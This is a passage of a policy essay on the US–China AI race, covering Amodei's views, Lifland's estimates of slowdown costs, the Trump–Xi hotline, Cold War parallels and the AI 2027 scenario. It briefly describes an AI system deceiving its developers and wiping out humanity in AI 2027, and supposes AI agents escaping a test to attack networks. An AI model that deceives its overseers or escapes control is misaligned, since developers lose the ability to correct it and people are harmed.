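| A 14-day wait for every model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Delaying the training run would put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

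If the estimates are roughly right, the proposed law would use up a lead of a few months and no more, so it fits Amodei's limit. Anthropic's own measures delay it by weeks at most. That is about as much restraint as one would expect from a company that wants to slow down but fears being overtaken.

Amodei is also franker in the November essay about Anthropic's own part in the race. He says a careful company can best influence others to adopt better practices when it leads, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Critics had complained for years that the company left this out of its reasoning. Amodei believes the benefits have outweighed the harm, and offers Anthropic's record as evidence. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

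Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei writes as if the right choices could make the risks very small, and says little about international coordination. Lifland thinks this would take many years, far longer than any American lead over China, so the United States will probably need an agreement with China whatever its companies do. On this view, fear of losing to China is a reason to negotiate sooner.

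### Trump and Xi

The two governments did talk when Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in September, less than two weeks after Trump had rejected a slowdown for fear of losing to China. Amodei praises the White House for taking steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation.

If a swarm of AI agents escaped from an American test and attacked Chinese networks, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate, and an early call over a hotline could prevent a dangerous response. A hotline could also help build the habit of exchanging information that a larger agreement would need. But it would not limit the speed of AI development, because a government could report an accident and keep training the model that caused it. The November 2024 agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions did not limit that speed either.

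The Cold War suggests that a hotline may change little. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, and the Soviet Union added hundreds in between. Rivals can negotiate and race at the same time, and they can most easily agree on avoiding accidents because neither has to give up an advantage.

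The talks do count against the strongest version of the prediction, that China will never accept any restraint and there is no point in asking. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, observed that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi's position. If Xi was at least as willing as Trump to discuss safety, Americans could not simply assume that China was the obstacle. But Xi's public position does not bind him either, and Chinese state media had just condemned the slowdown as containment. An offer to accept training limits that inspectors could verify would be a more serious test, and neither government is known to have made one.

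### Warnings that describe a race

Some people predict a race because they hope to prevent it. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (April 2025), by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, including Lifland. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month. AI takes over most of OpenBrain's research, and China steals one of the company's best models. In autumn 2027, OpenBrain finds signs that its newest system is deceiving it, while its Chinese rival is only a few months behind. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the Americans keep racing and the AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, they slow down and stay in control.

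Readers can conclude from this that a race would probably end in disaster, or that China is about to steal American AI and catch up. The authors wanted people to worry about both, but governments have far more practice responding to a foreign rival than to an AI that deceives its developers.

Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI became too dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. His answer shows that a senior official could read a warning about racing and still see China as the main difficulty. It isn't evidence that the scenario spread this belief, since Vance was already suspicious of China.

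The invented assurance game illustrates when a warning can backfire. In that game, a prediction started a race by raising a laboratory's suspicion of its rival from 0.2 to 0.5, past the threshold of 1/3. Suppose a warning raises suspicion by the same amount but also cuts the value of mutual racing from 2 to 0.5, because the laboratory now expects a race to end badly. The threshold then rises to 2/3, so the laboratory holds back even though it trusts its rival less than before. To avoid starting a race, a warning must make racing look bad enough to keep the threshold above the laboratory's suspicion.

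*AI 2027* may have made its readers too afraid of China. In the story, China's leader commits fully to AI in mid-2026, nationalises much of the country's AI research and starts gathering its chips at one enormous site. No such programme was publicly visible by December 2026, so readers who took the story as a guide to Chinese policy may have been preparing for a push that had not begun. There is no evidence that Chinese leaders held back because of the story, so there is little basis for calling the prediction self-defeating.

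The authors said they were aiming for accuracy, not recommending either ending, and they invited readers to argue with them. Their *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) responds more directly to the worry about inevitability by describing what they would rather see happen, an international deal to slow AI down. If a prediction of a race can fulfil itself, a believable account of mutual restraint might also do so.

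Lifland said in December that the United States should first pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. It should resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race "come what may", and then as slowly as it can without losing. The group calls this fallback Plan B. Under this approach, the United States would find out whether China will race by making an offer, whereas Trump and Amodei both treat the threat of a Chinese race as a reason not to stop.

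Plan B still depends on Americans judging Chinese intentions correctly, and they were badly wrong about Soviet missiles. It also includes measures to slow China down, which Chinese officials can read about before any talks begin. Some may conclude the offer is a trick. But Chinese officials also have a reason to negotiate seriously, because they know the Americans will start again if the talks fail.
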